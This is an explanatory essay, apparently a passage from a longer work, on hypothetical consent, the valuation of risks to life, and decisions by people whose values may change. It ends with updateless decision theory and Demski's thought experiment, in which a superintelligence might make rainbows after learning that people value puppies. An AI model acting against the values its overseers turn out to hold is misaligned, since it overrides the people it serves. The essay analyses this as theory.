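The buyer who disliked opera may have a good reason to pay for the conditional gift, but that alone does not entitle the friend to demand the money. The buyer neither promised to pay nor received anything. The friend's only argument for demanding the 15 is that the buyer would have agreed to the arrangement before the rehearsal.

In his 1973 essay *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considers whether you can be held to an agreement you would have made. Suppose you own a painting and on Monday don't know what it is worth. You would have accepted an offer of $100 that day. On Tuesday you discover that the painting is valuable. Dworkin thinks it would be unfair for a court to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. You were lucky that nobody made the offer on Monday, and the would-be buyer has no claim to share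 that luck.

### The agreement and the reasons for it

If you had signed a contract on Monday, the purchaser could hold you to it without showing that $100 was a good price. An actual agreement is a reason to enforce its terms, in addition to the parties' reasons for making it, even when one of them misjudged their own interests. A hypothetical agreement adds no such reason because, as Dworkin puts it, "it is no contract at all". Anyone who wants to enforce it has to rely on the reasons you would have had for agreeing and show that they still apply, but you would have accepted $100 because you didn't know what you had.

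Sometimes the reasons do still apply. Two people are playing poker and find in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests abandoning the hand, but the other refuses because they know they are about to win. The player who refuses would certainly have agreed to abandon such a hand if asked before the game, and that seems to count against them. Dworkin explains that mentioning this hypothetical agreement only points out that the proposal is fair and sensible, and that the player objects only because of the cards they hold. If the player could show that the proposal was unfair, it wouldn't matter that they would once have agreed to it.

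Suppose the player would have agreed to the rule only because they badly wanted a game and the other person would have insisted on it. That gives them no reason to accept the rule now. Similarly, a buyer who didn't know what a ticket was worth to them would have paid the opera company 52 because the alternative was no ticket. If the company never made the offer, it can't bill the buyer 52 after the rehearsal.

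The fact that a deal was in a person's interest at the time is not a reason to hold them to it if they never agreed. Dworkin calls this antecedent interest and points out that it changes with new information. If you hold a betting ticket on a long shot, it might be in your interest to sell it before the race for twice what you paid. But if you didn't sell, nobody may take it from you at that price when the horse is about to win.

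Dworkin was criticising John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, tastes or convictions. One defence of this approach is that ignorance stops people from bargaining for rules that favour themselves. Dworkin replies that ignorance also changes what is in their interest, by making them cautious. If the less cautious principles are plainly unfair, we can reject them for that reason and don't need the imaginary choice. If they aren't, we still need a reason why people who know their talents should accept what they would have chosen without that knowledge.

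Rawls answered that the agreement is purely hypothetical but takes place under conditions we do accept, or could come to accept after reflection. On this view, the imaginary choice helps us work out what those conditions imply, so the conditions have to justify the result.

### Losses that people accept in advance

The legal scholar Richard Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, gave the earlier standpoint much more authority. He argued that judges should choose the rules that create the most wealth, and he had to justify those rules to the people who lose under them. He claimed that someone who buys a lottery ticket without fraud or pressure has consented to losing. He said the same of business owners who fail because a competitor makes a better product, since the profits of business include payment for the risk of failure. Posner called this payment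 ex ante compensation and extended the argument to legal rules that nobody chose.

Posner's example was road accidents that are nobody's fault. Suppose each driver has a one in a hundred chance of injuring another driver in such an accident, and the same chance of being injured, with each injury costing 1,000. If injurers have to pay, each driver needs liability insurance, which costs 10 for the expected claims and, say, 5 for settling them. If victims bear their own losses, each driver needs accident insurance instead, which costs 10 for the expected claims and 2 for settling them. Every driver saves 3 under the second rule. On his account, a driver who doesn't insure and then loses 1,000 has consented to the loss, because they would have preferred the cheaper rule before the accident.

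Dworkin (1980), in *Why Efficiency?*, replied that having an interest in consenting to something is different from consenting to it. If you bought a losing lottery ticket, you can't ask for your money back. But if someone proved after the draw that you would have bought a losing ticket had a seller called, you would not owe the price.

Posner's accident rule is still easier to defend than the forced sale of the painting. Someone has to bear the cost of an accident, so judges need a rule, just as the poker players need some way to deal with the short deck. If nobody sells the painting, its owner keeps it. A rule that costs every driver less is good for people equally likely to be on either side of an accident, and judges can say so without mentioning consent.

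The argument is weaker for people who are always on the same side. A pedestrian with a one in a hundred chance of injury pays nothing if injurers are liable and 12 if victims must insure themselves. The drivers' savings do not compensate the pedestrian before or after an accident.

### A surgeon's bill

Courts sometimes make people pay under agreements they never made. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom*, decided by the Arkansas Supreme Court in 1907, a street car wreck had left A. M. Harrison unconscious with a fractured skull. A bystander sent for a doctor, who called in a surgeon, and they operated to try to save Harrison's life. He died without waking up, and the doctors claimed $2,000 from his estate.

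The estate's lawyers argued that Harrison had not agreed to anything and couldn't have. The judges accepted this but held that the estate owed a reasonable fee, an obligation lawyers call a quasi-contract. They quoted an earlier opinion that called the patient's supposed promise a "legal fiction", which courts use to provide a remedy when someone supplies necessary services in good faith to a person unable to contract for them.

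The estate also wanted the doctors to prove that the operation had done Harrison some good. The judges refused, because surgeons who work with proper skill and care earn their fee whether or not the patient recovers. In effect, the estate had to pay for an operation that had been worth trying, even though it turned out to be worth nothing.

But the Arkansas Supreme Court limited the doctors to fair compensation for their time, service and skill, "be the patient prince or pauper", and did not try to work out what bargain Harrison would have struck. A man with a fractured skull would presumably have given nearly everything he owned for a chance of survival, and local doctors customarily charged richer patients more. The jury had heard that Harrison's estate was worth about $18,500 and awarded $650, when witnesses had put the usual fee anywhere from $100 to $2,000. The court reversed that award.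 The custom of charging by wealth might help to interpret a real contract if both sides had it in mind, but there was no contract here to interpret. Two justices disagreed on this point and would have let the jury consider the value of the estate.

An actual agreement can set other terms. In *Guild v. Whitlow* (1924), the Arkansas Supreme Court held that a physician may agree to a fee that depends on a cure. Harrison might have preferred those terms, but the law does not supply them to someone who never asked for them.

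Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent matters when a patient is unconscious. If a bleeding man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. He would have consented at the time and in the circumstances of the decision, so he is no worse off for not having been asked. The owner of the painting would have consented on Monday, but the purchaser wants to enforce the sale on Wednesday, when the owner can answer and refuses.

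### A signature without equal knowledge

In 1990 a twelve-year-old collector, Bryan Wrzesinski, bought a baseball card from a shop in Illinois for $12 because an inexperienced clerk misread the ticket, which said "1200/.". The owner, Joe Irmen, said the price was $1,200, about what the card was worth, and sued to get the card back. Just before the judge was due to rule, the two sides agreed to auction it for charity.

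In *Unilateral Mistake*, the law professor Andrew Kull uses the dispute to explain how courts have traditionally treated such mistakes. By his own account, Irmen knew what his card was worth, so his mistake was unlike that of the painting's owner. Kull compares Irmen's situation with one in which the shop really does offer the card for $12 because the shop's owner doesn't know its value.

| What the owner intends | What the buyer knows | Traditional result |
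|---|---|---|
| To charge $1,200, but the clerk asks for $12 | That $12 is a mistake | No contract |
| To charge $1,200, but the clerk asks for $12 | Nothing to suggest a mistake | A contract, though a court may cancel it if the buyer has not yet relied on it |
| To charge $12, not knowing the card is worth $1,200 | What the card is worth | A contract, which stands |
| To charge $12, not knowing the card is worth $1,200 | No more than the owner | A contract, though a court may cancel it before the exchange is complete |

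The third case may seem the least fair, since the buyer profits from knowing more than the seller. Kull explains that the traditional test is whether each person chose the exchange. An owner who prices a card at $12 has chosen to sell it for that amount, however unwisely, unless they meant to ask for $1,200. Some later scholars want courts to police the fairness of the bargain itself, while others would require disclosure when it would make trade more efficient. Kull prefers the traditional test, partly because it is simple to administer.

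The rule has exceptions. The sale may not stand if the buyer and seller have a relationship of trust, or if the buyer obtained the information wrongfully. An English judge gave the example of a dealer, hired to clean a picture, who scrapes off some of the paint to look for a great artist's mark and then buys the picture cheaply.

If the owner had actually sold the painting for $100 on Monday, the sale would ordinarily stand, even if the buyer had recognised that the painting was valuable. Without a sale, the would-be buyer has no claim, even if neither of them knew on Monday what it was worth.

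### A payment that cannot compensate the person who dies

A disappointed opera buyer who is 20 worse off can be compensated with 20, but no sum can compensate a person who accepts money for a small risk of death and then dies. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argues that this undermines the usual way of pricing deaths in public projects.

The method he criticises is a compensation test. Each person who would lose from a project names the smallest payment that would make up for the loss. If those who gain pay these sums and still come out ahead, nobody is worse off and the project is a good thing. No finite payment is enough for someone who will die at once and can't leave money to anyone. To get a finite figure, the economist E. J. Mishan proposed asking people instead what they would accept for the risk of death.

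Suppose a project will kill exactly one of 100,000 residents, and each of them has an equal chance of being the victim. Each has wealth of 1,000,000. While they are alive, their utility is the square root of their wealth, and when they are dead it is zero. For a probability of death p, the smallest payment c that a resident would accept solves

(1 − p)√(1,000,000 + c) = √1,000,000.

| Chance of death | Payment the resident would accept | Payment divided by the chance |
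|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 2 million |
| 1 in 10 | about 235,000 | about 2.3 million |
| 1 in 2 | 3 million | 6 million |
| 9 in 10 | 99 million | 110 million |
| Certain | No payment is enough | – |

At 20 each, the payments come to 2 million, so the project passes the test if it brings benefits of 3 million. If the residents had known who would die, the project would have failed the test, because that person would have refused any sum.

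Broome gives several variations. The victim's name might become known tomorrow, so that the project would pass today but fail then. A computer might have put the name in a sealed box that nobody has opened. Or the government might know the name and keep it secret so that it can still compensate everyone cheaply. Mishan's method would also rank a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person. And if people ask for no compensation for a one in ten million chance of death, a project could kill five people at random in a country of 50 million with no recorded cost.

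The silent government resembles the card buyer who keeps quiet about what the card is worth, but it is more like the dealer hired to clean the picture, because a government is supposed to look after its citizens' interests.

Mishan argued that economists should accept each person's judgement of their own interest, including how much they would accept for a risk they understood poorly. Broome answers that even a person who knows the probability exactly doesn't know whether they will die. The government doesn't know who will die either, but it knows that someone will and that 20 won't compensate them.

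Broome thinks it would be absurd for governments to reject every project that causes a death. A compensation test can show that a project is good, but not that it is bad. If we compensated people in roses, many worthwhile projects would fail the test, because no number of roses makes up for a serious loss. Money can make up for more losses than roses can, but not for a death. The drawback is that the test can't help us judge most large engineering projects, since their construction often kills someone.

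Economists defended the ex ante method, including Jones-Lee (1979) in *Trying to value a life*, a reply to Broome. One point in its favour is that people take such risks for themselves. Someone who crosses a busy road to buy a newspaper accepts a tiny chance of a death for which no newspaper could compensate them. If all 100,000 residents had signed up for the project in return for 20, the victim could not have complained that anyone forced the risk on them, but they would still have been worse off, because nobody made good their loss.

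Another reply, which Broome sets out but does not endorse, is to add up people's welfare instead of their compensation. The dead would need an infinite payment only because money is useless to them, so that payment doesn't measure the welfare lost. Without the project, the 100,000 residents have a utility of 1,000 each, or 100 million in total. With it, the 99,999 survivors have about 1,000.01 each, again 100 million in total. So when everyone is alike and the number of deaths is certain, the ex ante payment of 20 is exactly enough to keep total welfare the same. Measured this way, a thousand deaths are also a thousand times as bad as one, whether or not anyone knows who will die. But this method offsets one person's death with small gains to the survivors, and someone who rejects that exchange will not be persuaded.

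The table shows a further problem with using compensation as the measure. When the risk of death rises ninefold, from one in ten to nine in ten, the payment rises more than 400-fold. *How to value a person's life* compares this to a measuring rod that keeps changing length, and argues that the true value of a risk is proportional to its probability.

The measure also changes with wealth. A resident with 4,000,000 would ask for 80 to accept the one in 100,000 risk, so the same project looks cheaper in a poorer town. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for valuing lives by willingness to pay in its 2023 estimates without adjusting for such differences in wealth. The agency relied on the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which requires only that the people who gain could compensate those who lose. Hypothetical compensation, like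 a hypothetical agreement, gives the losers nothing.

### What the friend may ask for

In the bad bargain, the friend bought the ticket because of the buyer's promise, and so may ask for the 40 even though the buyer is disappointed. An actual promise can bind even when the two people knew different things, but friends should be more candid with each other than strangers in a card shop. If the friend already had good reason to think the buyer would be bored and said nothing, the buyer could fairly object.

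With the late bill, the friend can also point out that the buyer has enjoyed a season of opera. Suppose there had been no promise, and the friend had left the ticket on the doorstep. Enjoying the season might create some duty to be generous in return, but the friend could have asked first, which Harrison's surgeons could not. Even when asking is impossible, *Cotnam v. Wisdom* supports a claim only for the reasonable price of what someone provided, not for the 100 that the season was worth to an opera lover.

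Equal ignorance can show that terms are fair, because nobody could have shaped them to suit their own position. This matters most when people need a common rule. For example, equal ignorance can help justify a park tax of 45 to a newcomer who values the park at 20, but the town should defend the tax as a fair way to pay for something everyone can use, not claim that the newcomer agreed to it. The buyer and the friend don't need a common rule for the conditional gift. If the buyer keeps the 15, the friend is no worse off than before and has no right to demand it.

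## How to average across selves with different tastes

The promise to pay 40 seemed worth making because the ticket's average value was 52. We get 52 by assuming that a unit of money matters as much to a buyer who turns out to dislike opera as to one who turns out to love it. Without this assumption, the average of the two valuations, 100 and 20, could be anything between them, including amounts below 40.

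### Four limits from two valuations

Under a flat bill of P, the buyer gains 100 − P if they like opera and 20 − P if they do not. Suppose each unit of money matters k times as much to the disappointed self as to the opera lover. The bill is then acceptable in advance if

0.4(100 − P) + 0.6k(20 − P) ≥ 0, which means P ≤ (40 + 12k)/(0.4 + 0.6k).

If money matters equally to both selves, k is 1 and the limit is 52.

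Now suppose the ticket matters equally to both selves, and one offers only 20 because parting with money bothers that self more. The self who offers 100 values each unit of money at 1/100 of a ticket. The other values it at 1/20, so k is 5. On average, a unit of money is worth 0.4/100 + 0.6/20 = 0.034 of a ticket. The most the buyer should pay for one ticket is therefore 1/0.034, or about 29.

The geometric mean, 100^0.4 × 20^0.6, is about 38. It averages ratios instead of differences, so an even chance that a ticket is worth twice its price or half its price counts as breaking even. It gives the same answer whether you measure tickets in money or money in tickets. It corresponds to a k of about 2.3 in the formula, but nothing about the buyer explains why money should matter 2.3 times as much to one self as to the other. It also fails when a good might be worth nothing. The roof repair is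 worth either 120 or 0, so its geometric mean is zero even if the roof is almost certain to fail.

If each self may refuse a flat bill, the limit is 20. This rule requires no assumption about k, but it doesn't account for the probabilities, so the limit would still be 20 if the buyer were 99 percent sure of loving opera.

| Assumption | Value of k | Most the buyer should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Money matters equally to both selves | 1 | 52 |
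| Only ratios count (geometric mean) | about 2.3 | 38 |
| The ticket matters equally to both selves | 5 | 29 |
| Either self may refuse | Not needed | 20 |

A buyer considering the ticket at 40 only needs to know whether k is less than 2. They have a 0.4 chance of gaining 60 and a 0.6 chance of losing 20, so the purchase is worthwhile if 24 is more than 12k. This holds if money matters less than twice as much to the disappointed self as to the satisfied one.

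### When money is a fair measure

Anyone who states both valuations in money and then averages them has set k at 1, usually without noticing. This is reasonable when the two selves differ in little besides their taste for opera. Whatever the buyer learns about their taste, they will have the same income and rent, and they would get the same enjoyment from the restaurant meals that the 40 could otherwise buy. The price should also be small compared with their wealth, since risk aversion is a separate reason for paying less.

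Suppose instead that the buyer already knows they love opera but has a 0.6 chance of losing their job, which would make each unit of money matter five times as much to them. They would again pay either 100 or 20, now depending on whether they keep the job or lose it, but they would enjoy the season equally in both cases. The right limit is 29. The error can also go the other way. If a new passion for opera makes the buyer want money for trips to Milan, so that money matters twice as much to the opera lover, k is 0.5 and the limit rises to about 66.

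Economists have the same difficulty when they compare utilities between people. If one person would pay 100 for an opera ticket and another would pay 20, the first may enjoy opera more or may have more money to spare. Choices among gambles show how strong a person's preferences are relative to each other, but not relative to anyone else's, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten wouldn't change any of that person's choices.

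### The two-envelope problem

The gap between 52 and 29 resembles an old puzzle. Someone puts money in one envelope and twice as much in another, shuffles them and hands you one. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much as yours, which averages 1.25 times as much, so you should swap. But the same reasoning would then justify swapping back. Ackermans (2025) traces some versions of the argument to an uncertain unit of measurement. Here the unit is the amount in your envelope, which is larger in one case than in the other, so you can't simply average multiples of it.

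The same mistake can lead the opera buyer either to buy a ticket priced at 40 or to keep the money. If they average the ticket's value in money, they get 52 and conclude that they should buy it. If they average the value of money in tickets, they find that 40 units of money are worth 40 × 0.034 = 1.36 tickets and conclude that they should keep the money.

Brian Tomasik describes a moral version of the problem on the website Reducing Suffering. You can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. You think an elephant is equally likely to matter as much as a human or a quarter as much. Helping the elephants is then either twice or half as good as helping the human, which averages to 1.25 times as good. But by the same method, helping the human is on average 1.25 times as good as helping the elephants.

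Tomasik argues that the solution depends on what you are unsure about. If you have a single standard, such as the amount of pleasure, but don't know how much pleasure elephants feel, you can measure everything in units of human pleasure and take the average. If you are unsure which standard is right, the standards have no common unit, so you can scale up either one until it determines the result, and no choice of scale is more correct than another.

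The problem can arise for one person with no money involved, as in an example by AlexMennen that Tomasik quotes. Suppose you prefer a film to an evening at home, and opera to a film, but you aren't sure how strongly. You think opera is equally likely to beat staying at home by twice as much as a film does or by ten times as much. You can have either the film or a gamble with a 20 percent chance of opera and otherwise an evening at home. If you set staying at home at 0 and the film at 1, opera averages 6 and the gamble is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the gamble wins. If you set opera at 1 instead, the gamble is worth 0.2 and the film averages 0.3, so the film wins.

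Most opera buyers want to enjoy their evenings and know how much they enjoy a restaurant meal. They are unsure only how opera will compare, so they can use the meal as their unit. The mountain lover, whom a season of opera would turn into someone with different values, has a harder problem, because the later self might also value restaurant meals differently. Tomasik would treat competing standards as factions in a parliament that bargain over resources, and some bargaining rules, such as John Nash's, need no common scale.

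### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a rule for people whose values may change. Let s be a way that the world and your values could turn out. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) Σᵢ αₛᵢ Uₛᵢ(a),

where P(s) is your present probability for s if you choose a, and Uₛᵢ(a) is the utility that your self at time i would assign to the result. The weights αₛᵢ add up to 1 within each s. Only the present self's beliefs count, because they should already reflect whatever evidence you have about what your other selves believe. Tastes are different, since there is no shared truth that every self's tastes are trying to match.

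In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. Today she gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, her values will change to suit the job, and she will give it 10. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7.

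The mountain lover would pay 30 today to avoid becoming an opera-goer, but after becoming one would pay 100 for a season ticket. If money matters equally to both selves and the present self has weight α, the ticket is worth 100(1 − α) − 30α, or 100 − 130α. At a price of 40, they should buy it only if α is below about 0.46.

Pettigrew finds few firm requirements on how to set the weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories, beliefs or values. A past self may also deserve weight if you benefit from their sacrifices, for example if they gave up holidays to save for the opera. He does not require equal weights, because a person who had to defer to selves they find alien might no longer recognise the decision as their own.

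Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, doubt that such considerations will make the weights definite enough to settle a choice. In their example, Anne is deciding between having a child and travelling. Her past, present and future selves score having a child at 2, 1 and 2, and travelling at 1, 2 and 1. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, travelling wins by 1.6 to 1.4. With 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, having a child wins by 1.6 to 1.4. Anne can defend either set of weights, so the rule mostly helps her see what her choice depends on.

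Pettigrew also has to answer the objection that the rule's result can depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Maura assigns a utility of 3 to seeing a biography of the president and −5 to seeing a political drama, and thinks a biography 75 percent likely. Noni's utilities and probabilities are the reverse. Each therefore expects a utility of 1 from going, compared with 0 from staying at home. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds average −1, and they should stay at home. A person's selves can disagree in the same way. Pettigrew answers that outcomes should be described in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about, which here means averaging the utilities for each kind of film.

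He defends ordinary weighted averages over geometric means because he thinks a compromise should be as close as possible to the views it combines. But this does not determine the price of the ticket, since ordinary weighted averages of utilities can give either 52 or 29, depending on the scale.

### Putting two selves on one scale

The unit and zero of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Pettigrew considers several ways to match the scales of different selves.

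The economist John Harsanyi suggested using empathy. The buyer would imagine being the opera lover with a ticket, then being the disappointed self with the money, and ask which is better. This is hardest when the other self is very different, which is also when the buyer most needs an answer.

Another method, the zero-one rule, gives each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and best outcome a utility of 1. The result depends on which outcomes you include. Suppose the worst is having neither the ticket nor any money, and the best is having the ticket and a sum M. Then k is (100 + M)/(20 + M). If M is zero, the ticket matters equally to both selves and the limit is 29. If M is 100, the limit is 43, and if M is 1,000, it is 51. Pettigrew objects that under this rule, a person would raise the utility of a lemon ice cream by imagining ever more horrible outcomes.

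A third approach, which Jacob Ross proposed for comparing moral theories, looks for outcomes that both sides value equally. Aneri might feel the same about ice cream after joining the police, but her utility for a whole life that includes chocolate ice cream has changed, because that life also includes her job. At most, the difference in utility between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same, which fixes the unit of her new scale but not its zero.

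The ordinary opera buyer needs only the unit, which restaurant meals can supply, because their taste will be the same whether or not they buy the ticket and they only have to compare gains and losses. The mountain lover also needs the zero, because buying the ticket determines which self will exist. The 100 that the later self would pay measures how much they prefer opera to no opera, not whether their life is better than the one they gave up in the mountains. The limit of 0.46 on the present self's weight therefore also assumes that the two selves would be equally well off without opera.

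Pettigrew's own method is to compare a change in how much you value something with a difference you already feel. Suppose the mountain lover now rates a life in the mountains at 50, a life at home at 20 and a life of opera at 0. They expect their rating of opera to rise by the present gap between mountains and opera, and their rating of mountains to fall by the present gap between home and opera. On today's scale, the later self would rate opera at 50 and mountains at 30. These two judgments fix the unit and the zero of the later self's scale. The change is not worth making, because staying in the mountains scores 50 and going to the opera scores less if the present self has any weight.

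The method works only if people can judge how strongly their other selves feel. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people often misremember how much they valued past experiences, and predicting the feelings of a self who does not exist yet is probably no easier.

### Selves who follow one another and selves who never meet

Pettigrew's formula applies the weights α to successive selves in a single life and the probabilities to alternative lives. A buyer has some freedom in setting the weights but should base the probabilities on the evidence. The opera lover and the disappointed self belong to alternative lives, so they get probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, however closely the buyer identifies with either.

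Suppose a different buyer knows they will love the first 40 percent of the season and be bored by the rest. The ticket might also be worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52 to them. This buyer is certain to get both parts, so the enjoyment at the start can make up for the boredom later. But when only one of the two selves will exist, and it turns out to be the disappointed one, that self pays 40 and nobody enjoys the gain that was supposed to justify the risk.

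Bykvist (2006) argues in *Prudence for changing selves* that some selves should be left out, because how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what is prudent. Suppose that if you marry you will prefer being single, and if you stay single you will prefer being married. On this view, the preference for marriage you would have if you stayed single doesn't count when you judge married life. Likewise, the mountain lover should judge a life of opera by the views they would hold at any point in that life, including their present reluctance, but not by those of an older self who had stayed in the mountains.

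Even the present reluctance may not belong in the calculation. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, separates attitudes that people actually have towards other periods of their lives from attitudes they would have if those periods were happening now. A young person who loves grapes probably doesn't care whether they will eat grapes in old age. In a case based on Thomas Nagel's, a person has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. The young self gives these periods 10 and −5, and the old self gives them −3 and 7. If each self really minds what the other does, all four figures count, and the total is 9. If each is only describing what they would want for themselves at the time, only the 10 and the 7 count, and the total is 17.

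Before choosing any weights, the mountain lover should ask what the 30 represents. It may mean only that they would hate to spend this weekend at the opera, in which case they have no real objection to a later self who enjoys it. But if they would be sorry to become that person, the 30 counts against buying the ticket.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

L. A. Paul raises the more basic problem that the buyer may be unable to put any figure on the ticket. Paul thinks that becoming a parent is often like tasting durian, because nobody can know what it is like without doing it. If the value of being a parent depends on what it is like, you cannot work out the expected utility of having a child beforehand.

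Pettigrew replies that people can be uncertain about their own utilities just as they can about the weather. In an invented example, 30 percent of parents give parenthood a utility of −12, 60 percent give it 3 and 10 percent give it 10. Someone who uses these percentages as their own probabilities has an expected utility of −0.8 for becoming a parent. The opera buyer's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 work the same way.

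Paul answers that a person who decides from statistics about others no longer chooses from their own point of view. Pettigrew responds that the statistics are evidence about the person's own future utility. That seems right for opera, where a buyer who asks similar people how they liked it is still trying to find out their own taste. Moss, whose epidural example showed how other people's reports can mislead, objects that probabilities based on such statistics are not knowledge. Pettigrew thinks well-supported probabilities are good enough to act on even if they are not knowledge.

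Another objection, which Strohmaier and Messerli attribute to Yoaav Isaacs, is that you cannot average other people's utilities without some way of comparing them. Asking newcomers what they would pay for an opera season doesn't avoid this, because richer people may give higher figures for the same enjoyment. A buyer should ask people with similar incomes, or ask how opera compares with other things they know and like.

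Paul proposes deciding based on whether you want to discover what the experience is like, whatever it turns out to be. Pettigrew objects that this leaves out most of what matters in the decision, such as whether you will enjoy the result. A person may be curious about parenthood and still have good reason not to have a child.

Reuter and Messerli asked people how they would decide whether to have a child, and found that people did not rate what parenthood would feel like above other considerations. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, found the same pattern among 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the feeling of being a parent 8.01, discussing the decision with a partner 9.27, and the financial costs 8.95. But the researchers suspected that people give less weight to whatever they find hard to judge, as a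 novice buying a diamond looks at its size and ignores its clarity.

They therefore asked participants to imagine spending 24 hours in a possible future as the parent of their own child, then returning with vivid memories and no time lost. Seventy-six percent said they would go, and 91 percent of those would pay for it. The figure was 96 percent among people who wanted children but were unsure, and 47 percent among those certain they did not. This suggests people wanted help deciding, though some may have been curious about the trip itself. One day would also reveal little about how years of parenthood might change their values.

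The amounts are hard to interpret. The median was $150, but the mean was $137,450, with answers as high as $10 million. If 76 people gave a figure, a single $10 million answer would add about $132,000 to the mean. The payments were imaginary, so the median is the better guide to what a typical participant would give.

A preview of the opera season would let the buyer decide about the ticket without averaging across their selves. But both selves would have to pay for the preview, so the buyer would still have to compare them when deciding how much to pay for it. If money matters equally to both selves and the ticket costs 40, the preview is worth up to 12, the same as the free rehearsal. If the ticket matters equally to both, the buyer would not pay 40 without a preview, and the highest fee F worth paying for one solves 0.4(60 − F) = 0.6 × 5F, so F is about 7.

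## Updateless choice when the agent's own values are uncertain

The argument for paying in the conditional gift relied on the buyer's aims staying the same. The policy's score of 31 also depends on a unit of money being equally important to both possible selves. If money matters k times as much to the self who dislikes opera, the score is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 15k, or 40 − 9k. When k is 5, the value at which the ticket matters equally to both selves, paying scores −5 and an updateless buyer should refuse. So a planner who doesn't know what they will care about has to decide how to score plans before looking for the best one.

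### Whose utility the plan should maximize

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this problem for a version of updateless choice meant for people with limited time. They think back to what they knew earlier, briefly look for the policy that would best serve their utility function given only that knowledge, and apply it to their present situation. The imagined earlier self lacks most of what the person now knows but still has the person's present utility function. Ngo finds this suspicious, because someone who doesn't know who or where they are would hardly know what they want.

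If the earlier self has to plan without that utility function, the plan must cover everything the person might come to want, as well as everything they might learn. Choosing such a plan means adding up the utilities of what are effectively different agents, and there is no standard way to do that. Ngo considered letting the earlier self also choose a procedure for working out one's values from experience, but dropped the idea. He then suggested using earlier preferences as well as earlier knowledge, including any preferences about how one's values should change. That gives the planner a basis for choosing, but it favours whichever self came first. For example, the mountain lover would have to judge a life of opera by the preferences of someone who can't stand opera-goers.

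Martín Soto replied that the problem goes away if you suppose you have always wanted only one thing, an unknown quantity U. Opera and mountains are then possible ways of getting U, and you can learn which works as you would learn any other fact. Ngo answered that nobody can observe U, so you would still need a procedure for inferring it. Soto agreed, but thought you could choose the procedure at the start and treat its results as observations.

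But Soto does not recommend living this way. He thinks real people form their values gradually, and that maximizing U would leave someone vulnerable to the possibility that they care a great deal about things that are easy to get, because the plan with the highest average might devote everything to that possibility.

Ngo thought this kind of exploitation could be acceptable, and gave an example. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in world P the reverse is true. You want only paperclips and find yourself in world L. Someone who wants only lollipops asks for your resources. They tell you that, before learning which world this was, they committed to giving all their resources to people like you in world P, provided that people like you did the same for them in world L.

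Suppose the two worlds were equally likely, and one person's resources make ten of the easy thing or one of the hard thing. Without the deal, you would have expected 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 paperclips. With it, you would have expected 0.5 × 20 = 10. The same numbers apply to the other person, with the two worlds swapped. So if you choose updatelessly, you pay.

Soto answered that this depends on the prior, and that nobody has a privileged way to set one for such things. A person who always takes the bet with the highest average payoff might also have to give up everything for the sake of a world where 1 + 1 = 3. Ngo agreed that some offers are absurd, such as one from a person who wants to create pain and points out that pain is easier to produce than pleasure. But he didn't think accepting some of these deals meant accepting all of them. Soto replied that a pure maximizer can refuse the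 absurd ones only by never taking the strange possibilities seriously, which turns a problem about how to choose into one about what to believe.

The lollipop case is easier to accept than the one that worried Soto. Both people in the lollipop case know what they want, and each expects to get nearly twice as much of it with the deal as without it. In Soto's case, a person who is unsure of their own values may adopt a plan that gives one possible self everything and the other nothing.

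### Puppies and rainbows

Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT* (updateless decision theory), works out when an updateless plan would do this. In the example, people are about to build an updateless superintelligence. They have narrowed human values down to puppies or rainbows and think the two equally likely. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and filling it with rainbows is worth nothing. The machine will find out which is true within three seconds of being switched on.

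The best plan depends on whether the people in each case care only about their own world or also about what the machine would have done in the other case.

| Plan | Average value if they care only about their own world | Average value if they care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
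| Make whatever they turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and making what people value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. An updateless machine therefore acts on what it learns. In the second column, someone who values rainbows gets 100 from the rainbows in each world, so always making them is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100. The machine then makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

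The second result occurs only if people care about the other world almost as much as their own. Suppose they give the other world a weight t, from 0 for no concern to 1 for equal concern. Always making rainbows is then worth 50(1 + t), which is more than 95 only if t is above 0.9. If puppies were worth only 40, the threshold would be 0.4, so a large difference in cost makes the problem more likely.

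Only the second column depends on how the worth of puppies compares with that of rainbows, a comparison Ngo found impossible to make. In the first column, people care only about their own world, so making what they value is best however the two compare. In the second, they care about both worlds, and raising the value of puppies from 90 to 108 makes puppies the best choice in every case.

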